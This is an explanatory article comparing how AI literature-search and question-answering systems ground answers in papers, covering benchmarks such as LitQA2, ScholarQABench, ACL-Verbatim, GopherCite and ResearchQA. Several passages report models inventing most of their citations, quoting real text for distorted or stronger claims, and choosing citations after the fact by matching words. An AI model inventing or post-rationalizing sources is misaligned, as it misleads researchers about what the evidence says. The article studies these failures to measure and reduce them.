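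Among statements with citations, 86.1% of PaperQA2's and 71.2% of Wikipedia's passed. Although PaperQA2 is built to write from retrieved evidence, 23 of its cited statements failed. In 12 of them, the text contradicted its sources, went beyond them or had no support in them. In another 10, the citation was misplaced or too broad, and the remaining statement was trivial. The grading was somewhat uncertain, since experts agreed on 31 of the 40 statements that more than one of them checked.

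### What newer systems reach

Later systems have passed PaperQA2's 2024 scores. *Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) reports 89% on the 49 LitQA2 questions that had been kept off the internet. The score came from running an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 32 times on each question and taking the most common answer. It is not directly comparable with PaperQA2's 66.0%, because the agent searched a collection of 5,519 papers instead of the whole literature, and the vote excluded runs that declined to answer.

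The test in *EMBL AI Librarian* is harder in one respect, because it removes the answer options. It uses the 91 LitQA2 questions whose source paper is available in full in the Europe PMC database, and an AI judge marks the answers. GPT-5.4 answered the questions in three conditions. The counts per 100 questions are again calculated from the published scores.

| GPT-5.4 with | Precision | Accuracy | Right | Wrong | Declined |
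|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 17.6% | 17.6% | 18 | 82 | 0 |
| Web search | 76.2% | 70.3% | 70 | 22 | 8 |
| Librarian's copied sentences | 82.6% | 78.9% | 79 | 17 | 4 |

The row without documents is a closed-book test. Memory seems to account for a fairly small part of the score, even though Narayanan and colleagues warn that copies of LitQA2 on other websites have plausibly entered training data. Online copies can also help a model that searches the web. Skarlinski and colleagues discarded some of their human results after finding that a Google search returned the answers. In the closed-book test, GPT-5.4 never declined to answer, although it was wrong four times out of five.

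*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) replaced LitQA2 with LitQA3, a set of 168 questions without answer options. GPT-5.2 Pro leads with 85.1% on Edison Scientific's *LABBench2* leaderboard, which covers models up to early 2026. A rerun reported on Inspect Evals' *LABBench2* (2026) page gave a similar result for the standard GPT-5.2 with tools, 79.9% compared with 81.5% originally. The leaderboard gives only one score per model, so readers cannot distinguish errors from refusals, as they can with LitQA2's two scores.

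On the same leaderboard, the best score for questions about a figure is 64.4% when the model receives the paper as a PDF and 42.6% when it has to find the paper itself. For questions about tables, the best scores are 88.0% and 70.0%. Supplying the paper therefore removes a large part of the difficulty, though questions about figures remain hard.

PaperQA2's successor gives the model more freedom. White, Braza and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing PaperQA3* that the agent can now open documents, look at chunks, figures and tables itself, and decide when to answer. They consider the older system's strict sequence unnecessary for current models, and report that the new version's high-effort setting beats GPT-5.2 Pro. Direct access to the page should make bad summaries easier to catch, but a freer agent has fewer fixed points at which a developer can check what evidence it used.

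### OpenScholar and the invented references

LitQA2 questions usually depend on one paper. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in February 2026) presents a system for questions that need several. The system searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 250-word blocks, and adds results from Semantic Scholar and a web search. A second model ranks the passages, and the system keeps at most three per paper. The model that writes the answer receives the passages themselves, whereas PaperQA2's answering model receives summaries.

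OpenScholar then revises its draft using up to three comments that the model writes on its own answer, for example that it covers only one kind of experiment and should add others. If a comment points to missing content, the system searches again and rewrites the draft with the new passages. Finally, it checks the citations. The model's idea of what is missing comes partly from its training, so outside knowledge influences the revision. This risk is limited if the model adds only what the new search finds.

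To evaluate the system, Asai and colleagues created ScholarQABench, which has 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. They score citations with Citation F1, which combines recall, the share of statements needing a citation that have a supporting one, and precision, the share of citations that are both relevant and necessary. Suppose three of the four statements in an answer that need citations are properly supported, and three of the five papers it cites are relevant and necessary. Recall is then 75%, precision is 60%, and Citation F1 is 67%. Like Evidence-F1, this measures whether the sources support the answer, not whether the model relied on them. An answer can also score well while leaving out most of what matters.

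*EMBL AI Librarian* compares several systems on this measure. The small version of OpenScholar scores 50.8 on biomedicine and 56.8 on neuroscience, close to PaperQA2's 56.7 and 56.0. GLM-5, a much larger model, scores 67.0 and 68.5 with a plain keyword search of OpenScholar's papers, and 73.8 and 79.4 with Librarian. Both a stronger model and better evidence seem to help.

In the OpenScholar study's best-known result, GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations when Asai and colleagues asked it about recent literature, though the references looked plausible. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* quotes the study's finding that even when the cited papers were real, most of their abstracts did not support the claims.

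GPT-4o had no papers to read in that test and had to produce titles and authors from memory. The result is a good reason not to ask a model for references without giving it a way to search. Newer models may have the same weakness. In *Zero hallucinated citations*, Koellinger and Ugot report that on 100 ScholarQABench questions, GPT-5.2 invented 59% of the papers it cited and Claude Opus 4.6 invented 62%. Their article promotes a competing product, SciWeave, for which they report no invented papers.

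None of these percentages estimates how often a model misreports a paper it has been given. A model answering from one supplied paper has no titles to invent, but it can still cite a real page for a false claim. GPT-4o's results with OpenScholar's passages are more relevant. Its citations pointed to real text, but its Citation F1 was only 36.3 on biomedicine and 21.9 on neuroscience. Some of the lost points may be for missing citations rather than false claims, so these scores are only a rough guide to how faithfully it used the passages.

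## ACL-Verbatim: answers made only of copied text

In PaperQA2 and OpenScholar, a model writes the final answer and can change the meaning of the retrieved passages. Extractive answering skips the writing step and returns only passages copied from the source. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for research papers and calls it "hallucination-free".

### From PDF to copied passage

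The papers come from the ACL Anthology, a public library of about 120,000 papers on computational linguistics. Software converted 114,475 of them from PDF to lightly formatted text. The converted text keeps tables and captions but has placeholders in place of all figures and some formulas. The system copies from this text, so any conversion errors in a copied passage also appear in the quotation.

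A program cuts each paper into chunks of 500 to 5,000 characters along its section boundaries. It keeps tables whole and starts each chunk with the section title, which helps the search find the right chunks.

ACL-Verbatim uses a classifier with 150 million parameters, very small by current standards, instead of a model that writes answers. The classifier takes the question and one chunk as input and estimates the probability that each token belongs to the evidence. Tokens with a probability above 20% count as relevant, and each unbroken run of them forms a span. The program drops spans shorter than 10 characters and joins neighbouring spans at most 20 characters apart, including the text between them.

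Suppose the invented depression study contains the words "correctly predicted recovery for 97 of the 120 patients (81%)". If the classifier marks everything except "of the 120", the program fills the gap and the user gets the whole phrase. If someone changed the figures in the paper to 77 and 64%, the system would return the new figures or nothing, because it can't write its own numbers. The design therefore guarantees that an answer's wording comes from the paper, but what the classifier learned in training can still affect which passages it picks.

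The classifier learned from labels produced by a larger model. Recski and colleagues generated 5,892 questions from 2,000 papers and had the language model Qwen 3.6 35B mark the relevant passages in the chunks a search returned. After filtering, about 21,000 question-chunk pairs remained for training.

### Twenty questions and a hundred chunks

The test questions also came from a language model. The team took one random chunk from each of 333 papers. For each chunk, the model chose three suitable question types from a list of 18, such as comparison or quantity, and wrote one question of each type that the chunk could answer. It then shortened each question to something a person might type into a search box. One question, about three conditions under which a parsing method treats two sequences as equivalent, became "parsing merge predicate sequence equivalence conditions". This produced 906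 queries, and the system retrieved five chunks for each.

People labelled only the first 20 queries, a total of 100 chunks. The annotators were language-technology researchers who co-wrote the paper. They decided whether each chunk was relevant to the query and, if so, highlighted the text that best answered it. If the evidence was a table or figure, they highlighted its caption. They found 47 relevant chunks and marked 78 spans in them.

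The parsing query shows how hard these judgements were. The search missed the question's source, a 1991 paper that lists the three conditions, and returned chunks from four other papers on parsing. The annotators judged two of the chunks relevant. They kept a single sentence from one, 92 of about 4,700 characters, and 76% of the text from the other. Neither passage comes from the 1991 paper, so a system could match the annotators perfectly on this query and still not answer the original question.

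Recski and colleagues give no figure for agreement between annotators, explaining that the complexity of the task limited their ability to measure it. Without that figure, readers can't tell how close a system that scores 53.6 is to human performance. It would be close if a second researcher's highlights scored 60 against the first's, but far below if they scored 90.

### What an F1 of 53.6 means for a user

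The main score is an F1 score that compares the words the system marked with the words the annotators marked. The last column of the table gives the number of the annotators' 78 spans for which a system returned at least half of the span.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 | Spans at least half returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL-Verbatim classifier | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 | 33 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 | 42 |
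| Qwen 3.6 35B, asked for paragraphs | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 | 48 |
| Mistral Small, asked for paragraphs | 34.2 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 59 |

Annotators had highlighted about two thirds of the words the classifier returned, but it missed more than half of the words they highlighted. The language models found more of the highlighted words but also returned more irrelevant text.

The classifier looks weaker, though, when judged by passages, which are what a user sees. It missed most or all of the text in 45 of the 78 spans the annotators highlighted. About half of the passages it returned lay mostly outside those spans, compared with 42% for GLM-5. Someone using it on a single paper would still have to read around each passage and look for what it left out. It is better suited to highlighting search results than to providing complete answers.

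The classifier's strength is ignoring irrelevant chunks. For a query about how many training examples remained after downsampling in hate speech detection, one retrieved chunk described a hate speech dataset at length without mentioning downsampling. The classifier returned nothing from it, while several of the language models picked out dataset sizes or remarks about merging labels. Across the test, the classifier returned nothing for 60 chunks, although only 53 were irrelevant, so it missed relevant text in at least 7. Mistral Small, when asked for paragraphs, returned nothing for only 35, so it took text from at least 18 irrelevant chunks.

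The classifier's 5-point lead over GLM-5 is uncertain. Recski and colleagues tried four cut-offs on the same 100 chunks, and 20% gave the best result. With a cut-off of 50%, the classifier scores 49.3, barely ahead of GLM-5. The test also used only twenty queries, so another twenty might change the order, and the comparison leaves out the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Still, the result shows that a model that takes about half a second per chunk on an ordinary processor can compete with far larger ones at this task.

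### GopherCite, where the quotation came after the answer

Tying answers to exact quotations predates ACL-Verbatim. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. GopherCite wrote a claim in its own words, then the title of a web page or supplied document, then a quotation from that source between special marks. Once the model had opened a quotation, the software could restrict it to tokens that continued an exact passage in the source.

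To train GopherCite, the team showed an existing model a few examples of this format and had it generate tens of thousands of answers. People picked out about 5,000 good ones as the first training set. Raters then compared pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learned from 33,242 such pairs to predict which answer people would prefer. The team used the reward model for further training and to choose the best of up to 64 candidate answers to a question.

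Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On 115 factual questions, 80% of GopherCite's answers passed both tests, compared with 83.5% of the reference answers prepared by people. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, 67% passed. The system could reply "I don't know" when the reward model's score was low. When it attempted only 70% of the questions, the pass rates rose to over 90% on the factual questions and over 80% on the explanatory ones.

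These are measures of support. For reliance, the order of writing matters. With a question *q* and documents *c*, the model's probability for a response splits into

P(answer, quotation | *q*, *c*) = P(answer | *q*, *c*) × P(quotation | answer, *q*, *c*).

The model generates the answer first and then a quotation to support it, so the quotation may be a post-rationalization. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does nothing to ensure that the quotation is the reason for the answer. The reward model also received only the quotation, not the rest of the document, so it couldn't penalize a quotation that the next sentence contradicted.

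An exact and relevant quotation can still support a false answer. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, 59.3% of GopherCite's answers were plausible and supported, but only 22.2% were truthful and informative.

### Quotations that the software fills in

Current products can use software, rather than the model, to copy quotations. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature in which software extracts a document's text and divides it into sentences. Claude writes its answer with citations in a standard format, and the software turns each citation into the quoted text and its location, given as a page range for PDFs. *EMBL AI Librarian* similarly uses sentence numbers to get its evidence.

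This protects the quotation but does not constrain the claim beside it, which Claude still writes in its own words. A claim may also come without a quotation, so Anthropic advises developers who extract data from documents to check that each value has a citation. The feature cannot cite images, including scanned pages without extractable text and evidence that appears only in a plotted curve. At launch, Anthropic (2025) reported that the feature raised "recall accuracy" by up to 15% over most custom-built alternatives in internal tests.

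Large models now copy so accurately that misquotation is a minor problem even without such software. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and told them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but its quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%.

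In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks to lower the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. Most failures were like this, and the missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the sections the model had read. When an AI judge searched those sections, the share of supported claims rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. The low score therefore mostly reflects quotations that are too short rather than claims with no basis in the guideline. But in 49 of its 658 claims, Claude Opus 5 distorted the quoted text by making a recommendation stronger or extending it to more people.

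### Is copied text free of hallucination?

An extractive system avoids that kind of distortion because it writes no claims. Whether it is "hallucination-free" depends on the definition. In their introduction, Recski and colleagues count irrelevant output as hallucination, along with false and nonsensical output. Their own system is not hallucination-free by that definition, since about a third of the words it returned were outside the annotators' highlights. A genuine quotation can also be a hallucination under the definition based on support.

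An exact quotation can misrepresent its source, as an example from the introduction to *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022) shows. Suppose a reader asks whether copied text is always faithful to its source, and an extractive system returns this span from the paper: "if the content is extracted from the source, it is guaranteed to be faithful". The span is copied exactly, answers the question and would link to the right page, but the paper argues the opposite. The full sentence begins by saying that earlier findings may give researchers this impression, and the next two sentences ask whether it is always true and answer that it is not.

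This answer would pass a check that the quotation appears in the paper, and the word-level score would not reveal the problem either. If annotators had highlighted all three sentences, which total 38 words, the system's 14 words would have 100% precision and 37% recall, giving an F1 of 54, about the same as ACL-Verbatim's overall score. A system that copied whole sentences would keep the words about an impression, but it could still stop before the sentence that rejects the view.

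The text around a quotation can also mislead. ACL-Verbatim is built on VerbatimRAG, which Kovács, Schmitt and Recski (2025), in *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, first applied to hospital records. In that version, a language model drafted a short template and the software inserted copied sentences into it. Their sample answer begins with the statement that an emergency repair "was performed due to" the items that follow. The list includes the patient's ruptured aneurysm and the operation itself, and ends with a note that the wound was healing well. Every item is genuine, but the introductory wording wrongly presents the healing surgical wound as a cause of the surgery.

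Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates can introduce hallucinations. They also had to keep answers under 75 words, so a model often rewrote the copied sentences, and the answer was no longer verbatim. The project's website, KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG*, still advertises an approach that "prevents hallucination" and lists templates among its features. The ACL-Verbatim test covers only span selection, so it would not catch an error in a template.

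Copied fragments can create a false statement without any added words. Zhang, Wan and Bansal had people examine 1,600 summaries that 16 systems made by copying from news articles, and 30.3% had at least one problem. The most common problem, found in 15.4% of the summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" whose meaning was unclear without the preceding text. One summary put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", as if they had died collecting rubbish on Mount Everest. In the article, they died trying to climb it. Summaries that took an article's first three sentences had the fewest problems, which suggests that one continuous passage is safer than several fragments. These systems are old and summarized news, so 30.3% is not an estimate of how often copied answers about research papers have problems.

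Some questions have a correct answer that the paper never states. A reader of the invented study might ask how many patients got a wrong test result. The answer is 120 − 97 = 23, but if the paper doesn't print 23, an extractive system can only show 120 and 97 and leave the subtraction to the reader. Questions about something the paper never mentions, such as the brain scans, are also a problem, because an empty result could instead mean that the search or the classifier missed a passage.

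These limits affected the results of *Evaluating Extraction-Based RAG* (Kunerth, 2026), which compared VerbatimRAG with systems that write their own answers to questions needing a long reply. VerbatimRAG's answers were more faithful and more concise than those of a strong competitor, but less complete and less cohesive. When the systems had to find the passages themselves, VerbatimRAG scored slightly below the best of the others because it could not make up for a poor search by generating text. Some of that deficit is desirable when answers must come only from the source, since a model that answers correctly from the wrong passages has probably drawn on outside knowledge.

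## ResearchQA: checking that every quotation is in the paper

ACL-Verbatim prevents misquotation by having software do the copying. Open Paper, an app for reading research papers with an AI assistant, gives the model more freedom. The model writes its answer in its own words but must attach a word-for-word quotation to each claim, and a program can then search the paper for that quotation. Imran and Solanky (2026), in *ResearchQA*, call this rule a citation contract and test how well eight models keep to it. Both work at the company Khoj. Imran, writing in *Open Paper*, a launch post for the app, promised answers "with citations you can verify". (The ResearchQA that *LitTraceQA* cites is a different benchmark, from 2025, with questions drawn from survey articles.)

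### Questions written by a model

Imran and Solanky had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the whole benchmark, which has 6,211 questions on 494 open-access papers in eight fields, including mathematics, public health and history. For each paper, they told Gemini to pick three to five passages, write a lookup question and a comprehension question about each passage, and then add two or three multi-hop questions and two or three adversarial ones.

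| Type | What the answer needs | Example for the invented drug study |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | A fact from one passage | How many patients took part? |
| Comprehension | An interpretation of a passage | What do the authors think the blood test is good for? |
| Multi-hop | Evidence from two or more distant sections | Do the design and results justify the conclusion about prescriptions? |
| Adversarial | Noticing a false premise, or that the paper doesn't cover the topic | How much better did the drug work than the placebo? |

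Gemini also wrote the expected answers and chose the evidence. For each section that an answer needs, it copied up to three passages. Each passage is meant to support the answer on its own, and a model gets credit for quoting any one of them. Imran and Solanky decided against a single reference passage because models often quoted good evidence from elsewhere in the paper, which QASPER's Evidence-F1 can penalize.

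### Finding a quotation in text from a PDF

An exact search for the quotation often fails because software rarely extracts the text of a PDF cleanly. Suppose the invented study prints "The test identified 97 of the 120 patients", with a line break inside "identified". The extracted text may have "identi-" on one line and "fied" on the next, or it may store the letters "fi" as a single character (a ligature). The search would then miss the quotation even if the model had copied the printed sentence perfectly.

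The matcher converts the quotation and the paper to a standard form before comparing them. This removes differences in line-end hyphens, ligatures, quotation marks and spacing. If it finds no match, it removes all the spaces from both and searches again, which helps when the software has split a word in the middle.

These adjustments can change a score a lot. In the medical experiment by Zhang and colleagues, only 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the guidelines character for character. Another 23.9% matched once the checker ignored differences in capital letters, symbols and formatting.

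Imran and Solanky considered comparing embeddings instead, the lists of numbers that retrieval systems use to represent meaning. They rejected this because an invented quotation on the right topic could pass. If the paper says that the test was right for "97 of the 120 patients (81%)" and the model quotes "109 of the 120 patients (91%)", the embeddings would probably be close because both phrases are about the same thing. The false quotation would fail a search for the exact characters.

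Looser text matching has a similar weakness. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging how new a paper's ideas are, accepts a quotation when a score based on matching words exceeds 0.6. The score is based on the similarity 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in the two texts. A ten-word quotation with one figure changed still has a similarity of 2 × 9/20 = 0.9 to the original, so a quotation with a false number could easily pass the 0.6 cut-off.

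Strict matching, however, can reject an honest quotation. *GRACE* (2026), a paper that presents a set of questions about Canadian law, reports that a model often joined the opening words of a legal provision to the subparagraph that applied and left out the text between them. A plain search would have counted these quotations as fabricated, so *GRACE* also accepted quotations whose separate pieces all appeared in the law. Imran and Solanky describe no such allowance. Adding one would carry some risk, since genuine fragments can combine into a false statement, as in the summary about climbers and rubbish on Everest.

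### Scoring one answer by hand

ResearchQA has four scores that need no AI judge. Citation accuracy is the share of a model's quotations that the matcher finds anywhere in the paper. Citation precision is the share that match one of the passages Gemini listed as evidence. Section coverage is the share of required sections from which the model quoted at least one listed passage. Refusal correctness, which applies only to adversarial questions, is 1 if the model declines to answer or if all its quotations are in the paper, and 0 otherwise.

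Suppose that answering the multi-hop question about whether the study's design and results justify its conclusion requires evidence from the methods, results and discussion. A model gives these four quotations.

| Quotation | In the paper? | Listed as evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: "all patients received the same drug" | Yes | Yes |
| Results: "97 of the 120 patients (81%)" | Yes | Yes |
| Introduction: "many patients respond slowly to treatment" | Yes | No |
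| Discussion: "the test helps doctors change prescriptions" | No | No |

Three of the four quotations are in the paper, so citation accuracy is 0.75. Two match listed evidence, so precision is 0.50. The model quoted listed evidence from two of the three required sections, so coverage is 0.67. If this had been an adversarial question, the made-up quotation would have reduced refusal correctness to 0.

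None of these scores depends on what the model wrote in its own words. They would be the same whether it concluded that the test is useless or that every doctor should adopt it. Claims without quotations don't count either, so an answer with ten claims and a single genuine quotation has a citation accuracy of 1. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of claims with citations separately and found that it was only 49.6% for GPT-4.1-mini.

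An AI judge, also a Gemini model, covers some of what these scores leave out. It compares each answer with the expected answer and rates its factual accuracy and completeness, each from 1 to 5.

### What eight models scored

Imran and Solanky ran each model on the same 100 questions through Open Paper, which searches the paper for relevant passages before the model answers.

| Model | Citation accuracy | Citation precision | Section coverage | Refusal correctness | AI judge: accuracy (1–5) |
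|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.817 | 0.723 | 0.955 | 0.870 | 5.000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.834 | 0.647 | 0.902 | 0.783 | 4.970 |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.840 | 0.744 | 0.776 | 0.783 | 4.906 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.786 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 0.870 | 4.910 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.809 | 0.569 | 0.876 | 0.739 | 4.980 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.845 | 0.716 | 0.843 | 0.739 | 4.802 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.835 | 0.491 | 0.913 | 0.652 | 4.990 |
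| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.636 | 0.478 | 4.745 |

Developers have since released newer models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, all of which Zhang and colleagues tested on their medical questions.

Imran and Solanky conclude that the models are about equally good at getting facts right and differ mainly in the evidence they cite. The AI judge's scores only weakly support the claim about facts. They are so close to the maximum that they could hardly reveal a difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro got its perfect 5.000 by matching expected answers it had written itself, and the judge was another Gemini model. The judge also doesn't receive the paper. In an earlier version, the team asked it whether answers were grounded in the paper, and every model scored 5.000.

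Some answers also seem to be missing from the judge's averages. An average of 100 whole-number marks has at most two decimal places, but the judge's averages for GLM 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B have three. If the missing answers were failures, these averages are too high.

Citation precision partly reflects how much a model quotes. Gemini 3 Flash covered 91% of the required sections, but only 49% of its quotations matched listed evidence. GPT-4.1 had the highest precision but covered only 76% of the sections. A model that quotes more is more likely to include something from every required section, but also to quote passages that Gemini didn't list as evidence, which lower its precision even when they are genuine.

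Citation accuracy varied most between models on multi-hop questions, from 0.444 to 0.821. Every model scored at least 0.703 on lookup questions.

### Are the missing quotations made up?

Models in ResearchQA have a citation accuracy of about 0.8, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that at least some of the failures are not invented quotations. They tested two of the same models and found that 97.4% of GPT-5.4's quotations were genuine, compared with 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. In ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 scores 0.834 and Haiku scores 0.845, the highest of all eight models.

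One likely reason is that the models received different kinds of text. Zhang and colleagues gave the models sections of text and searched for the quotations in those same sections. Open Paper gives the original PDF to models that can read it, but its matcher searches text extracted by separate software. If that software garbles a table or drops a line, a correct quotation can still fail. The matcher repairs common errors but can't restore missing words. The documents (papers versus medical guidelines) and the instructions to the models also differ, so the comparison can't show how many of the failed quotations were invented. A person could find out by looking up a sample of them in the PDFs.

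### Problems with the refusal score

Refusal correctness has the widest range of the four measures, from 0.478 to 0.870, but all eight models' scores are multiples of 1/23, so the sample must have contained only 23 adversarial questions. One answer therefore changes a model's score by more than four percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 passed 20 questions, and GPT-OSS-120B passed 11. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 68% to 95% for 20 passes and 29% to 67% for 11. GPT-OSS-120B is probably worse than the top two, but a different set of questions could easily change the order of the other models.

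The scoring rule matters even more. At first, a model passed only if its quotations came from a short list of passages that refuted the false premise. Gemini compiled the list and often included only one passage or none, so a model could reject the premise, quote other relevant text and still fail. Imran and Solanky changed the rule to accept any quotation that is in the paper, which raised scores by about 65 points without any change in the models. That figure must be a rough average, because GPT-OSS-120B scores only 48 under the new rule and so can't have gained 65 points.

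The new rule can pass a bad answer. Suppose a reader asks how much better the drug worked than the placebo, and a model replies that it worked much better, quoting "97 of the 120 patients (81%)". The study had no placebo group, so the comparison is baseless, but the answer scores 1 because the quotation is in the paper.

A good answer can also score 0 because of a single quotation. For example, a model might explain that the study had no placebo group and support this with three genuine quotations and one that the matcher can't find. This puts models that quote more at a disadvantage. If each quotation has an 85% chance of passing, independently of the others, an answer with one quotation passes 85% of the time, but an answer with four passes only 52%.

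Failures of this kind probably explain most of GPT-OSS-120B's low score. It failed 12 of the 23 adversarial questions. On these 23 questions, the lowest-scoring model averaged 4.478 for accuracy from the AI judge, a total of 12 marks below the maximum. Even if that model was GPT-OSS-120B, at most three of its answers could have received the lowest mark, which is for answers that contradict the expected one or are made up. So most of the 12 failed answers probably dealt with the false premise reasonably well but included a quotation that the matcher couldn't find.

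All of this assumes that the questions are sound. The team looked at individual questions during development, but nobody has checked them systematically, and no independent experts validated a sample. If Gemini missed a placebo group described in an appendix, it could have labelled an answerable question as adversarial. A model that answered that question correctly with real quotations would then get full marks for refusal correctness without refusing anything.

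### A real quotation may not support the claim

Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5's quotations were genuine but often too short to fully support its claims. A string matcher can't detect this problem. It would rate Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 almost equally, because they attached genuine quotations to 100% and 97.9% of their claims, respectively. Yet the quotations fully supported 73.5% of Gemini's claims and only 33.1% of Kimi's.

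Long sentences are part of the reason, because they contain more details for a quotation to cover. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, but even among sentences of similar length, their quotations gave full support less often. Most models improved when Zhang and colleagues told them that quotations must support every point in a sentence, though a gap remained.

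Citation precision is the closest ResearchQA comes to measuring whether a quotation supports the model's claim. However, the listed passages are meant to support the expected answer, which may differ from what the model wrote. If the model claims that the drug cured 81% of patients and then quotes "97 of the 120 patients (81%)", the quotation counts towards precision even though the 81% is the accuracy of the blood test.

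Checking whether a quotation supports a claim means comparing their meanings. Zhang and colleagues used an AI judge for this and compared its verdicts with those of two people on 70 cases. The two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.853, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge agreed with each of them at similar levels, 0.858 and 0.810. Both people co-wrote the study, but they didn't know the judge's verdicts.

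### Did the quotation lead to the answer?

Even a genuine quotation that supports the claim may be a post-rationalization, chosen to fit an answer the model already had. *ProvenAI* (2026) separately measures the evidence a system retrieved, the evidence it cited and the evidence that influenced its behaviour. ResearchQA measures only cited evidence, so it can't detect post-rationalization.

Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether a model chooses its citations by matching words. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it a question and five Wikipedia passages, and took a short phrase from one of the cited statements in its answer. They then added the phrase to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The added phrase was no real evidence for the statement, so citing that passage would suggest that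 the model was matching words.

When they added the phrase to a random passage, Command R+ cited that passage in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for passages it had already cited for something else. These percentages include only cases where the model repeated the original statement, which it did about two thirds of the time.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* repeats the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and adds a control. The effect of the added phrase is the difference between two rates:

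effect = P(model cites the passage | phrase added) − P(model cites the passage | phrase not added).

The control makes Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% hard to interpret. A model that already cites a passage for one statement may keep citing it regardless of what is added. In the repeat, Qwen had cited all such passages before the phrase was added and cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time afterwards, so the effect was negative. Counting only citations attached to the statement in question gave a positive effect of 11 to 20 points.

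For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the rate without the added phrase is zero by design, so the whole rate counts as an effect of the phrase. It was 14.0% on the question set that Wallat and colleagues used, 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on one based on other web pages. The 14.0% is about a quarter of Command R+'s 57%, but the models, the added phrases and the scoring all differed.

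In one case, the question was who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. Qwen answered "Heath Ledger" and cited a passage about him. The experimenters then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. Qwen gave the same answer but now cited that summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

This shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show that Qwen answered from memory. Qwen may have taken the answer from the Ledger passage and then cited the wrong source. The cartoon passage also did contain the words after the edit, so a model told to cite the passages might reasonably have cited it. Nobody checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often that explanation fits. Testing whether the answer itself depends on the paper would require a counterfactual document.

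### Evidence in tables and figures

ResearchQA's questions never require a model to interpret a chart or the layout of a table, and its matcher searches only text. If a paper showed the accuracy of the blood test only as the height of a bar, a model would have no text to quote. The selection also left out some papers with many images or complex tables.

*LitTraceQA* requires a system to locate its evidence instead of quoting it. The system has to name the relevant papers, give the page and the number of any table or figure it used, and answer the question. Each part gets its own score, and a strict joint score requires every part to be right. Of the 4,978 questions in the larger collection, 26.9% have a table as their main evidence and 22.7% a figure. The builders also tried the questions on three models without the papers and removed those that the models could answer reliably. All three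 models failed on 61.9% of the remaining questions.

A correct location is only a rough guide, because a system can name the right table and read the wrong row. The evidence labels can also mislead. One sample question, labelled as based on a figure, asks how much two robot-control methods improved success rates. The listed evidence includes sentences from the papers' opening pages that give both numbers, so a system could answer the question without looking at a figure. *LitTraceQA* describes no human review of the questions and reports no results for systems with access to the papers, so it doesn't yet show how well models handle this kind of evidence.

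*VisProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ReViE, a dataset of 3,941 questions about scientific documents. The model receives images of every page and has to draw a box around each piece of evidence and give its page and section. It also labels how the evidence supports the answer. The label is "quotation" if the answer is stated in the evidence, "compression" if the answer summarizes the evidence, and "inference" if the answer requires a comparison, a calculation or other reasoning. GPT-5.6 helped prepare the evidence and labels, and human annotators and experts reviewed them.

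The strictest score, Typed-F1, gives credit for a box only if its page, section and label are all correct. The credit is the area that the model's box shares with the reference box, divided by the total area the two cover. With P boxes from the model and G in the reference,

Typed-F1 = 100 × 2 × (sum of credits) / (P + G).

Suppose the reference has two boxes and the model draws one, which has the right labels and gets a credit of 0.5. The score is 100 × 2 × 0.5/3, or about 33.

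Wei and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for this task. It scored 75.7 for finding the right pages and 53.2 for the right sections, but only 5.5 on Typed-F1. The best commercial model they tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored 3.2 on Typed-F1, but it is a small, older model, so the results don't show what the strongest current models can do. Typed-F1 is also harsh on evidence in text, because a box around a single line gets no credit if it is one line too low. Sometimes another part of the page would support the answer just as well.

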